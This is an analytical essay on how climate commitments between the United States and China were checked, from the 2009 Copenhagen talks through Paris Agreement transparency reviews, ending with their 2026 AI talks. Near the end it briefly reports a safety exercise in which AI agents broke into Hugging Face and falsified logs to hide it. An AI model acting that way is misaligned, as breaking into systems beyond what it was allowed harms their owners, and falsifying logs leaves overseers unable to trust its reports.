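Verification could have had an indirect effect through the Senate. In remarks quoted by Lee and Johnston, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who strongly supported the bill, gave two reasons for wanting outside checks on China. He felt that the United States had been "burned" when partners failed to comply with free trade agreements, and he said that a lack of checks helped opponents who argued that the bill would drive jobs abroad. An early Chinese offer of international review would have weakened the opponents' argument, but it might not have changed enough votes, because senators from coal states also objected to the cost.

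### The goal for 2050

China's refusal had its clearest effect on the long-term goals. The leaders' draft set a goal of halving world emissions by 2050 from the 1990 level, and an accompanying goal would have had rich countries cut theirs by 80%. Even with so large a cut by rich countries, the global goal would have left other countries little room to emit.

Let world emissions in 1990 be 100 units, with rich countries responsible for 60 and developing countries for 40. The 60/40 split is only illustrative. By 2050:

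world total = 50

rich countries = 0.2 × 60 = 12

developing countries = 50 − 12 = 38

Developing countries would have 38 units, slightly less than the 40 they emitted in 1990, when hundreds of millions of their people had no electricity. The result changes with the assumed split:

| Rich countries' share in 1990 | Rich countries in 2050 | Developing countries in 1990 | Developing countries in 2050 | Change for developing countries |
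|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 11 | 45 | 39 | −13% |
| 60 | 12 | 40 | 38 | −5% |
| 62.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 70 | 14 | 30 | 36 | +20% |

The two goals together let developing countries emit more than in 1990 if the rich-country share is above 62.5%, and require them to emit less than in 1990 if it is below. But in every row developing countries would have between 36 and 39 units, far less than they already emitted by 2009.

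Converting the units into tonnes shows why Chinese officials objected. Given Lü Xuedu's figure for world emissions in 1990 and the 60/40 split, all developing countries together could emit about 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050. China alone emitted three quarters of that in 2005. If its economy grew by 8% a year and it exactly met its own pledge for 2020, its emissions that year would exceed the 2050 allowance for the whole developing world by 30% to 43%.

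Population growth tightens the limit further. UN demographers then expected the population of developing countries to grow from roughly 4 billion in 1990 to nearly 8 billion in 2050. If 38 units of emissions are shared among almost twice as many people as 40 units were, emissions per person would have to fall by about half. The roughly 1.3 billion people in rich countries would still emit about twice as much each as people in developing countries.

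Third World Network, an advocacy group that works with developing countries' negotiators, gives a larger figure in its *Draft TWN Analysis on the Copenhagen Accord*. It calculated that developing countries would have to cut total emissions by 20% and emissions per person by 60%, which it called unjust. The 20% seems to come from mistakenly treating the rich countries' 80% cut in their own emissions as 80% of the world's total cut. On the 60/40 split, developing countries' total cut is 5%. The group's point about fairness still holds, because it depends mostly on emissions per person.

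Many participants found it harder to understand why China also wanted to remove the rich countries' own 80% goal. The British weekly New Statesman reported that Merkel was furious and that the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, protested strongly. Four explanations are on offer:

- A European official told the British newspaper The Independent that China expected to be a developed country by 2050 and did not want to constrain its growth. An 80% cut for "developed countries" might then apply to China too.
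- The Accord kept the aim of limiting warming to two degrees. Anyone who combined that limit with a fixed share for rich countries could work out what remained for the others.
- The negotiating text from the convention's working group still included options for rich countries to cut by more than 95%, or by more than 100% by 2040. Agreeing to 80% would have settled that argument near the bottom of the range.
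- Lynas claimed that China wanted western leaders to take the blame for a weak deal. Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal?* (2009) reprinted the opening of his article.

The first three explanations follow from China's known interests and can all be true. Lynas offered no evidence of a plan beyond what he saw in the room, and China had enough reason to object without such a plan. Lee and Johnston add that Chinese and Indian negotiators removed numbers so that nobody could present the Accord as a replacement for the Kyoto Protocol. Ramesh told the Indian parliament on 22 December that the developing countries had been "entirely successful" in protecting the Bali plan.

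If China had agreed, the Accord would have included a 2050 goal that the G8, a group of large industrial powers, had already endorsed. Critics could have judged later pledges against that goal, but it would not have changed any government's 2020 target, and no one in Copenhagen was proposing to make it enforceable.

### No formal adoption

The dispute over verification cannot explain why the COP only took note of the Accord. *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, an article in an economics journal, records that the five leaders settled the wording on Friday evening and that the three-page text was ready by 11 p.m. Rasmussen opened the closing session four hours later. Delegates then objected to the way the text had been produced, the temperature limit and the money.

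*The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky 2010) names Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua as leaders of the opposition and reports their charge that the small group had staged a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt the text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Under the two-thirds rule that Papua New Guinea had requested on the opening day, about 65 of the convention's 194 members would have had to vote against the text to block it, but six countries stood out as objectors.

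The COP had lacked a voting rule since its first session, so critics of the conference concentrated on the Danes. Meilstrup describes the Danish organisers as divided from the start. The environment ministry had the experience of UN climate talks, but a new secretariat in the prime minister's office made the final decisions. The heads of the two teams quarrelled openly for years. One senior official told Meilstrup that they formed "two, separate mental tracks".

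The Danes also misjudged the role of COP president, who is supposed to help the parties find common ground and support the working groups without making their own proposals, but Danish ministers wanted to lead. They had sought the presidency partly to repair their country's reputation after a Danish newspaper's cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad caused an international crisis, and they campaigned to make failure politically damaging for everyone. The campaign led 122 leaders to say they would attend. Having staked their reputations on a result, these leaders were unlikely to wait for working groups that were still arguing over unresolved text.

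The late change of chair may also have hurt the talks. Rasmussen took over from Connie Hedegaard on 16 December, as negotiators were reaching the hardest questions. Hedegaard had run six informal meetings of 20 to 30 ministers since 2005, through which she had come to know Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate official. Rasmussen had become prime minister only in April 2009 and, according to The New York Review of Books, had almost no experience of international politics.

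Bodansky conceded the Danes' mistakes but thought the outcome would have been "much the same" without them. He was probably right about the content of the Accord. It is less clear that the conference would still have failed to adopt it, because the complaints that Saturday morning were largely about procedure. Earlier conferences had also relied on small groups to finish a text, and other governments had accepted the results. At Copenhagen, many delegates learned of the deal from the news. Hunter partly blames Obama for this, because he hurried to announce the agreement to an American audience before the conference had seen it. If a trusted chair had first presented the text to the full conference, delegates might have been less angry. But Bolivia and Venezuela also objected to the substance, and one firm objection was enough to block consensus.

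The conference's failure to adopt the Accord mattered less than it seemed that morning. By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries, which produced over 80% of world emissions, had sent the secretariat their plans or their support for the Accord. But without a formal decision, it was unclear who would write the guidelines for international consultations and analysis. Bodansky thought the Accord's supporters might have to write them themselves if a few countries kept blocking.

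### What the American negotiators wanted

The dispute over verification explains little of the three failures, although Hunter thought the United States had drawn its "line in the sand" on that issue. There are three common explanations of why.

The first explanation is that the United States mainly wanted assurance that China's reports were accurate. American officials had grounds to distrust some of them. In the month of the summit, the UN body that ran the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme suspended approvals for dozens of Chinese wind farms. It suspected that China had lowered its own subsidies to make the projects eligible, which China denied. *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, a commentary by John Lee, a critic of Beijing, adds that Chinese projects had received almost half of all the scheme's credits, worth over a billion dollars. But a government that mainly wanted assurance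 would have asked what "consultations and analysis" involved before declaring itself satisfied, and Obama accepted the phrase without a definition.

Domestic politics fits the record better. Obama needed something to show senators like Whitehouse, and an undefined procedure could do that for a while. Lee and Johnston point out that the final wording resembled what American and Chinese officials had been discussing quietly for months, and they suspect that the public confrontation was partly staged for an American audience. They also consider "transparency" a more hostile word than MRV because it has overtones of arms control and human rights. This argument is weak, since Hu Jintao had endorsed "full transparency" in November.

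The third reading is that the Americans wanted China to take the blame. John Lee approvingly called Clinton's offer of $100 billion a year "a clever trap", because poor countries would blame China for the loss of the money if it refused verification. Ramesh described a similar tactic but objected to it. He said that Obama repeatedly told the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get no money unless the BASIC countries signed, and that Bangladesh's prime minister asked Ramesh whether India would deny her country the funds. He also alleged that European and American leaders had planned to announce a breakdown and hold the four BASIC countries responsible.

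Ramesh was defending his own government's decision to sign, so his claim about a planned breakdown needs corroboration, and nobody has supplied any. The pressure is well documented, because Clinton and Obama stated the condition in public, and it seems to have worked. Ramesh said that none of the four leaders wanted responsibility for a collapse, and that China was particularly wary. But Obama spent his last hours in Copenhagen persuading the four to sign, which is hard to reconcile with wanting them to refuse. He used the threat of blame to get a deal, though it would also have protected him at home if the talks had failed.

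The tactic had drawbacks. According to Lee and Johnston, Xie Zhenhua shouted at Obama during one meeting, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate. They also point out that the United States, which usually tries to keep India and China apart, had united them against it.

### Why Chinese negotiators refused

John Lee thought Beijing feared what foreigners would find. China's provinces took about two weeks to compile their economic figures each quarter, much faster than many developed countries, and rarely missed their targets. He argued that visiting experts would discover how little control the central government had over 45 million local officials and some 120,000 state-controlled companies. Foreign governments might then conclude that China could not keep its promises even if it wanted to.

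The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes between the national and provincial figures for 2010 supports him on the quality of the data. It fits his argument about secrecy less well, because Guan's team found the gap in statistics that China publishes. The American proposal did not include the teams of foreign inspectors "roaming China" that he imagined. Fear of exposure also does not explain why India, whose statistics were not at issue, objected in the same terms.

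The sovereignty explanation has better evidence, since governments and campaigners with nothing to hide in China made the same argument. Third World Network's analysts complained that consultations and analysis would open unsupported actions to international scrutiny, which developing countries had resisted for years. They regarded paragraph 5 as a concession by the South and worried that "international" MRV of supported actions could mean external inspectors. China had accepted outside checks under the credit scheme, where foreigners paid, which matches the distinction Chinese negotiators drew from the beginning between supported and unsupported actions.

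China also used the issue as leverage. Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* notes that China refused until the last minute to accept language that might lead to international verification. Casey and Loven reported the Chinese concession on the same day as Clinton's offer. This timing does not show that the objection was insincere, because a negotiator with a sincere objection can still choose the most advantageous moment to drop part of it.

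Conrad, who interviewed officials in several Chinese ministries, doubts that China had a single settled motive. It had changed its domestic climate policy very quickly, but its leaders had not yet turned those new interests into a coherent foreign position. They were still attached to older principles, and the resulting inconsistencies hurt the talks and gained China little. Chinese commentators were also divided. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *A danger or an opportunity?*, a review of the Chinese debate after the summit, found that the country would not sacrifice growth for international commitments but did want to restructure its economy. Cao thought that China had bought time by refusing, and that it had no good reason to avoid its responsibilities at home or abroad.

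### Was it a contest over relative gains?

Some analysts see the summit as part of a larger rivalry between the United States and China. *Plan B*, from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, calls the two countries' growing competition central to the inaction. American Diplomacy's *The Best of a Bargain in Copenhagen* (2010) asks whether the talks showed that power had already shifted away from the United States. Both raise the question of what states want from cooperation, which political scientists had debated since the 1980s.

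In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of what became known as neorealism, argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so a state that feels insecure must ask how the gains from cooperation will be divided. Its rival may turn a larger share into power and use it later. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it better off (an absolute gain) because the deal would leave it worse off compared with its rival (a relative loss).

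Joseph Grieco gave the idea a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. U is the value the state places on the deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to one country and 14 to its rival. If k is 0, the first country values the deal at 10. If k is 1, it values the deal at 6 and still accepts. If k is above 2.5, the value is negative and the country refuses, even though it would have gained 10. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between allies.

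Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states often fail to cooperate because they fear cheating, and that institutions help by providing information about who keeps their promises. On this view, verification can solve the problem. Grieco replied that states also worry about how gains are divided, which better information does not settle. In a 1993 essay, Keohane accepted that relative gains can matter, but said they matter most when there are only two important players and one side could use its extra gains against the other. He expected them to matter much less when many states are involved or the shared benefits are large.

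Some of the American record fits Grieco's theory of relative gains. Senators objected that factories would move to China, and American negotiators insisted on symmetry. But losing those jobs would have hurt American workers even if China had gained nothing, so relative gains are not needed to explain the senators' objection. The United States also signed the Accord on very unequal terms, pledging an absolute cut while China's intensity target let Chinese emissions keep rising. A government that cared strongly about relative gains would have fought over that difference, but Obama's negotiators did not contest the Chinese target and argued instead about how to verify it.

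The Chinese record fits the theory even less well. If Beijing had cared mainly about its position relative to the West, it should have welcomed the 80% cut that rich countries wanted to impose on themselves. Instead, Beijing had that goal removed, which makes more sense if Chinese officials feared limits on China's own growth. India's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the theory. It had a long border dispute with China and good reason to worry about Chinese power, yet Ramesh said the two delegations worked "very, very closely together".

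Keohane's account fits the dispute over verification, which was at least partly about information, but it does not explain the rest of the summit. After the five leaders agreed on how to review China's reports, they were no nearer to a treaty, because Chinese and American negotiators still disagreed about who should accept legal duties and how much each should pay.

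## 2010 to 2026: how climate agreements settled the question of checking

The Copenhagen Accord promised "international consultations and analysis" (ICA) of developing countries' reports without settling who would write the rules. Governments took on that task in December 2010 at the next COP, in Cancún, Mexico. Their decisions brought the Accord's main elements into the convention, according to C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun*, and all the major economies had explicit pledges under the convention for the first time. Bolivia objected, as it had in Copenhagen. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, answered that consensus did not give one country a veto over more than 190 others, and declared the text adopted.

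### The rules for consultations and analysis

The Cancún text kept the Accord's promise to respect national sovereignty and added two more. ICA was to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", a formula repeated in UNFCCC's *Composition, modalities and procedures of the team of technical experts*, the COP's 2013 decision on who would do the work. Between 2010 and 2013, conferences in Cancún, Durban and Warsaw answered the questions that the drafters of the Accord had left open:

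| Question left open in 2009 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who does the analysis? | A team of technical experts, followed by a workshop where other governments put questions |
| Does anyone publish a finding? | Yes, a summary report, which the experts finish in consultation with the country |
| How often? | Once for each report, which most developing countries owe every two years |
| Can outsiders ask for the data behind a report? | They can ask for clarification, but only within the reporting guidelines |

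Under the Durban guidelines of 2011, developing countries were to file a first biennial update report by December 2014, except that the least developed countries and small island states could report when they chose. Each report had to contain an emissions inventory for a year no more than four years before the filing date, a description of the country's actions to limit emissions and their effects, an account of the country's domestic checking, and a list of the support it needed and had received.

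The experts could check whether the report included all this and was clear enough to follow, and could help the country identify the training it needed. They could not discuss whether its policies were appropriate. The Accord had mentioned guidelines for domestic checking without saying who would write them. The Warsaw conference also wrote these guidelines, but made them voluntary.

In the autumn of 2009, the United States had proposed a published report by foreign experts and a session of questions from other governments. It obtained both, but with a guarantee to China that neither would end in a judgement on its policies.

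### China's first report goes through the procedure

China submitted its first report on 12 January 2017, two years late. It had started work only in 2015, after the GEF, the fund that pays for such reports, granted it $900,000. The report's inventory covered 2012 and put total emissions at 11.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, before counting the carbon that forests absorb.

Six experts from Antigua and Barbuda, Georgia, Greece, Malaysia, New Zealand and South Africa met in Bonn from 22 to 26 May 2017 to review China's emissions report. They put written questions to Chinese officials through the convention's secretariat. They sent China a draft of their findings on 11 August, China returned comments on 10 November, and the two sides agreed the final text on 28 March 2018. On 3 December 2018, at the COP in Katowice, Poland, Chinese officials presented China's report to other governments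 and took questions. This was nearly two years after China had filed the report and six years after the emissions it described.

The second report followed on 25 June 2019, and a new team of eight experts analysed it. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) makes it possible to see which of the first team's points had led to changes:

| What the experts raised in 2017 | What China answered | What the 2019 report contained |
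|---|---|---|
| Which IPCC methods each part of the inventory used | A list, sector by sector | A detailed table of methods |
| Sources of China's own emission factors | Partial clarification | The sources, but not the values |
| Only totals for coal, oil and gas use | There was too much data; more would follow in another report | Activity data for the energy sector |
| The gap between two ways of calculating carbon dioxide from fuel | Under 5%, too small to mention | A statement that the gap was under 5% |
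| Inventories for 1994, 2005 and 2012 that did not match in scope | It would recalculate 2005, but most of the 1994 data were unavailable | New figures for 2005 and 2010, none for 1994 or 2012 |
| How anyone verified the results of a single policy | Domestic checks covered only the overall result; China needed help with this | The same system, and no foreign help so far |

One way of calculating carbon dioxide emissions adds up the fuel that each sector burns. The other starts from the national supply, which is what the country mined and imported minus what it exported or stored. If a country loses track of small coal mines, the two results should differ. China reported 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy in 2012, so a 5% gap would be more than 400 million tonnes. The experts asked for the difference twice and both times received only an upper limit.

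China's reply on verification is surprising because its delegates had insisted in 2009 that their own authorities would verify China's actions. In 2017 Chinese officials told the experts that the domestic system measured the combined result of all policies, and that they had no way to verify individual ones. They also could not add up the savings they claimed from separate energy policies, because some overlapped. For example, the saving from "non-fossil fuels" included the savings listed separately for wind and solar power.

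In the second round, China more often cited the rules when it declined a request. Officials said they had omitted the values of emission factors, the emissions of several other gases and a recalculation of earlier years because the guidelines did not require them and staff and money were short. The experts could only note that the information "could facilitate a better understanding". Scientists had been arguing since 2015 over one of those values, the carbon content of Chinese coal, and the procedure gave the experts no way to settle the dispute.

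The recalculation of 2005 was the most important change, because China measured its carbon-intensity pledge from that year. Going by the growth rates in the second report, China emitted about 6.38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005, about 7% more than the roughly 5.97 billion in the first report. Raising only the 2005 figure would make China's record look better. If the 2020 figure stayed the same, a 40% cut in intensity would become one of about 44%. So it mattered that China had also applied the new method to 2014.

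### Where the corrections came from

By the time the first experts met, Chinese statisticians had already corrected the largest known error. Guan and colleagues had shown in 2012 that provincial energy data implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide for 2010 than the national data. After an economic census, the National Bureau of Statistics raised its national figures, and in November 2015 the New York Times reported that China had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had disclosed. For 2012 the difference was about 600 million tonnes of coal. If half its weight was carbon, burning it produced

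0.6 × 0.50 × 3.67 ≈ 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

That is more than Germany emits in a year. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the missing coal was likely of poor quality. About fourteen months later, China's first report to the UN put the uncertainty of its whole 2012 inventory at 5.4%, or about 640 million tonnes, which was considerably less than the census had just changed the estimate for that year.

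The revision went in the direction Guan's team had pointed, towards the higher provincial numbers, but that does not prove that foreign or academic criticism caused it. The bureau had also revised its energy data in 2006, and a census that visits small firms would find unrecorded coal even without complaints from abroad.

Research on the carbon content of coal lowered the estimates again. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) found a lower emission factor for coal, but also estimated that China had used 10% more energy from 2000 to 2012 than national statistics showed. With both changes, they put 2013 emissions from fuel and cement at about 9.1 billion tonnes, 14% below other leading estimates. The official figures may have other faults, but China did not use this research to report lower emissions. Its first report gives 8.7 billion tonnes from energy in 2012 and about 0.8 billion from cement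 and other mineral products, which together exceed the study's total for 2013.

Air measurements did reveal emissions missing from official reports, but of a different gas, CFC-11, which destroys ozone and warms the climate. This industrial gas has no natural source to complicate the readings, and the Montreal Protocol had banned its production worldwide from 2010. Using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. China tightened its inspections, and later measurements showed emissions falling back.

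In its second climate report, China stated that in 2016 it had destroyed 13,300 tonnes of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. That is equivalent to about 156 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The experts recorded the claim without comment. Stanley and colleagues (2020) compared such claims with atmospheric measurements. The reductions announced by China and India should have cut world emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but emissions reached a record of almost 16,000 tonnes in 2018. Either the reductions had not fully happened or some factories were producing the refrigerant without reporting it. The measurements were global, so they could not by themselves show how much of the excess came from China.

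Carbon dioxide emissions remain much harder to check by satellite. NASA launched a replacement for its lost carbon satellite in July 2014, and in 2017 researchers used its readings to estimate the emissions of a few large American power plants to within 1% to 17% of reported values. But this works only where the satellite passes close by in suitable weather. Scientists who estimate national totals from such data usually take fossil fuel emissions from the official statistics and calculate what forests and soils absorb, so their results cannot be used to test those statistics.

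Canada raised the subject with China in April 2026. In the reply, published in UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to* (2026), Chinese officials said that their inventory team had compared its calculated figures with published estimates from air measurements, but that those estimates still varied more from year to year. The team uses satellite data only to locate fires on farmland. This explanation is scientifically reasonable, although a government with something to hide could give the same one.

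China's own census did the most to correct its carbon dioxide record, and independent researchers using published Chinese statistics were the first to show that a correction was needed. ICA made the reports easier to follow and probably helped produce consistent figures for 2005, but it did not uncover any missing coal. Air measurements provided nearly all the evidence on CFC-11, because outsiders could detect the gas without anyone's permission.

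### One set of rules for everybody

While China was preparing its first report, the two governments were negotiating a new treaty. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping, who had succeeded Hu as China's president, announced their next targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and would get about a fifth of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. The two leaders left the question of checking to the treaty negotiations.

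In a joint statement in Washington in September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi supported a stronger transparency system with "reporting and review" of both action and support, and flexibility for developing countries that needed it because of limited capacity. Six years earlier, American negotiators had failed to get the word "review" into the rules for China's actions. Part of what had changed was the commitment to be reviewed. China would choose its own target, as it had in 2009, and the treaty would not make achieving it a legal duty. The rules would also apply to the United States and everyone else, which made it harder to describe them as a special burden on China.

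Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, followed this formula closely. Every party must report its emissions and its progress towards its target, and international experts review every report. Rich countries must also report on the support they give. The terms "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", which developing countries had secured for themselves in Cancún, now apply to every party.

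Governments wrote the detailed rules at the Katowice conference in December 2018. The first biennial transparency reports were due by the end of 2024, with new ones every two years. Expert reviewers check whether each report follows the rules and suggest improvements. They issue a "recommendation" if a country has left out something mandatory and an "encouragement" if it has left out something optional. They may not make political judgements, assess whether a target is adequate or question whether a policy is appropriate. After the review, other governments question the country in writing and then in a public session, called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress.

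The old list of industrialised countries no longer determines whose report undergoes expert review, but a developing country that lacks the capacity to follow particular rules may apply looser versions of them. The country decides this for itself, though it must explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will have it. Reviewers may not question that decision or ask whether the country could have managed without the looser rule.

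### China under the common rules

China sent in its *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024) at the end of December 2024, on time. It used flexibility on several points, and the published answers show how much this mattered in practice:

| Full rule | Looser rule | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Latest inventory no more than two years old | Three years | Reported 2021 in a 2024 report |
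| An inventory for every year since 1990 | The base year of the target, and every year from 2020 | Reported 2005, 2020 and 2021 |
| Projections of future emissions | Encouraged, but not required | Reported none, and plans none for the second report |
| A visit by the experts to the country | A review of several countries' reports from one place | Chose the central review |

*Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, by Gao, Ma and other officials who took part, describes the review of China's first biennial transparency report. The Chinese team received more than 80 written questions, starting on 20 August 2025. Seven experts, from Brazil, Cuba, El Salvador, Japan, Norway, Russia and Türkiye, then examined the report from 15 to 19 September. Many questions were about missing information. The Chinese officials concluded that next time they should explain why a rule did not apply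 instead of just "skipping" it.

In the spring of 2026, Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom sent China written questions about its emissions inventory. Japan and the EU both asked why the inventory stopped at 2021, and received nearly identical answers. Chinese officials wrote that the country has a vast territory and a huge number of emission sources, and that its statistics take time to collect and verify. South Korea asked about the missing years, and the officials answered that China lacked comparable statistics going back to 1990 and that they would try to develop them.

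Canada asked about China's new method for calculating carbon intensity. China had previously divided carbon dioxide from energy use by economic output. It now also counts emissions from some industrial processes, including the use of coal and other fossil fuels as raw materials for chemicals. Officials presented this as an improvement because the target now covers more emissions. The Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, took a similar view in an August 2026 article, which it lists beside its *Assessing China's NDC Progress* (2025).

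The answer listed each added process but gave no figures for earlier years under both methods. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the change makes the target harder or easier to meet. If emissions from the added processes have grown more slowly than the economy's other emissions since 2005, counting them makes the measured cut larger without any change in actual emissions.

These exchanges are milder than what the American delegation asked for in 2009, but they are public and leave a written record that other governments can consult. They are also slow. When Chen (2026), in *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*, presented the report on China's behalf on 13 June 2026, the latest inventory was for 2021, which had ended more than four years earlier. It showed emissions of 13.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including the effect of forests and land, up 4.3%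 from 2020. A report that ends in 2021 could not have shown a later peak, though Dialogue Earth's *China's carbon peak yet to come* took it as confirmation that emissions had not peaked.

Outsiders have to use other sources for recent emissions data. Early in 2026, Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, an independent research group, used China's monthly fuel and industrial statistics to estimate that the country's carbon dioxide emissions had been flat or falling since the spring of 2024.

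The peak matters more now because China's next target is measured from it. In September 2025 Xi announced that by 2035 China would cut its emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak, its first absolute reduction target, according to Down To Earth's *China's new NDC sidesteps climate stardom*. The pledge named no peak year, so checking it will require reliable emissions figures for every year around the peak, but will no longer require figures for economic output.

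### Whether China kept its 2020 pledge

The government announced in *China's Policies and Actions for Addressing Climate Change 2018* (2018) that carbon intensity was already 46% below the 2005 level, more than the promised 40–45% cut. The official reduction for 2020 was 48.4%, and Chen gave 50.9% for 2021.

The published inventories allow a rough check. China's carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 6.38 billion tonnes in 2005 to 11.62 billion in 2021, or 1.82 times. Official growth rates imply that the economy grew to about 3.58 times its 2005 size. The cut in intensity is then

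1 − (1.82 ÷ 3.58) = 49%

This is close to the official figure, although it counts industrial processes as well as energy and combines inventories from two reports. But the calculation relies on China's own growth rates, and those are in dispute. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), four economists, among them Chang-Tai Hsieh of the University of Chicago, estimated from tax records and other data that officials had overstated growth by 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. If they are right, output in 2020 was about 12% smaller than reported, and the true cut in intensity was

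1 − (0.516 ÷ 0.88) = 41%

China appears to have met the lower end of its pledge, 40%, even on a sceptical estimate of its growth, though with little to spare. It would have missed that target only if officials had overstated output in 2020 by about a sixth, which means overstating growth by roughly one percentage point in each of the fifteen years. Other economists think the official growth rates are closer to the truth, which would leave a comfortable margin.

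The pledge also included two other goals, both easier to meet. Forests held 6.5 billion cubic metres more timber in 2021 than in 2005, five times the promised increase. According to official figures, non-fossil energy made up 15.9% of consumption in 2020, against a goal of about 15%.

American negotiators in Copenhagen had worried about whether China would do what it promised. China probably did, but its promise allowed emissions to grow, and they rose by about 80%. The United States met its pledge to cut emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that net American emissions were 13% below the 2005 level in 2019 and 21% below it in 2020.

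### The United States leaves

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden reversed it in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States therefore took no part in questioning China that spring. It also does not have to file the next transparency report, which is due from every party by the end of December 2026. By July 2026, 134 parties had filed their first reports and 86 had completed expert review, according to UN Climate Change (2026).

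The United States still has its older duties under the 1992 convention. On 7 January 2026 Trump directed his government to leave the convention too, but a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives written notice, so the country will remain a member until at least January 2027. Until then, it must send the secretariat a full emissions inventory every April. It missed that deadline for the first time in April 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency had compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a copy through a freedom of information request and published it. In September 2025 the agency proposed to stop requiring most large industrial plants to report their emissions, which would remove one of the sources outsiders use to check the American total.

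## 2023 to December 2026: AI commitments between the United States and China, and how they could be checked

The United States and China no longer question each other about emissions under the Paris Agreement, but during 2026 they reopened talks on AI. By December they had agreed to discuss its risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in certain military decisions. They had not agreed to limit the technology, and none of their announced understandings gives either government a way to check whether the other is complying.

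### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation about American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but neither explained how the other could confirm it.

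Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Former American officials thought safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That argument may persuade people in Washington, but a Chinese official could take it as a reason to say little in the talks.

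Officials discussed AI in September during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in a Chinese state-run newspaper, called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published nearly identical paragraphs about AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that both leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

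The paragraph does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, an American government broadcaster, that he expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy also interviewed by VOA, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computer systems in either country.

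This had already happened in the United States. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from OpenAI, an American developer, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. This would be self-reporting rather than remote monitoring, since each government would learn only what the other chose to pass on. It could still prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

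Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods would not require either government to share test results, so this would not be a check on commitments either.

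Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific, but his versions of it, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, differ in scope:

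- People should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

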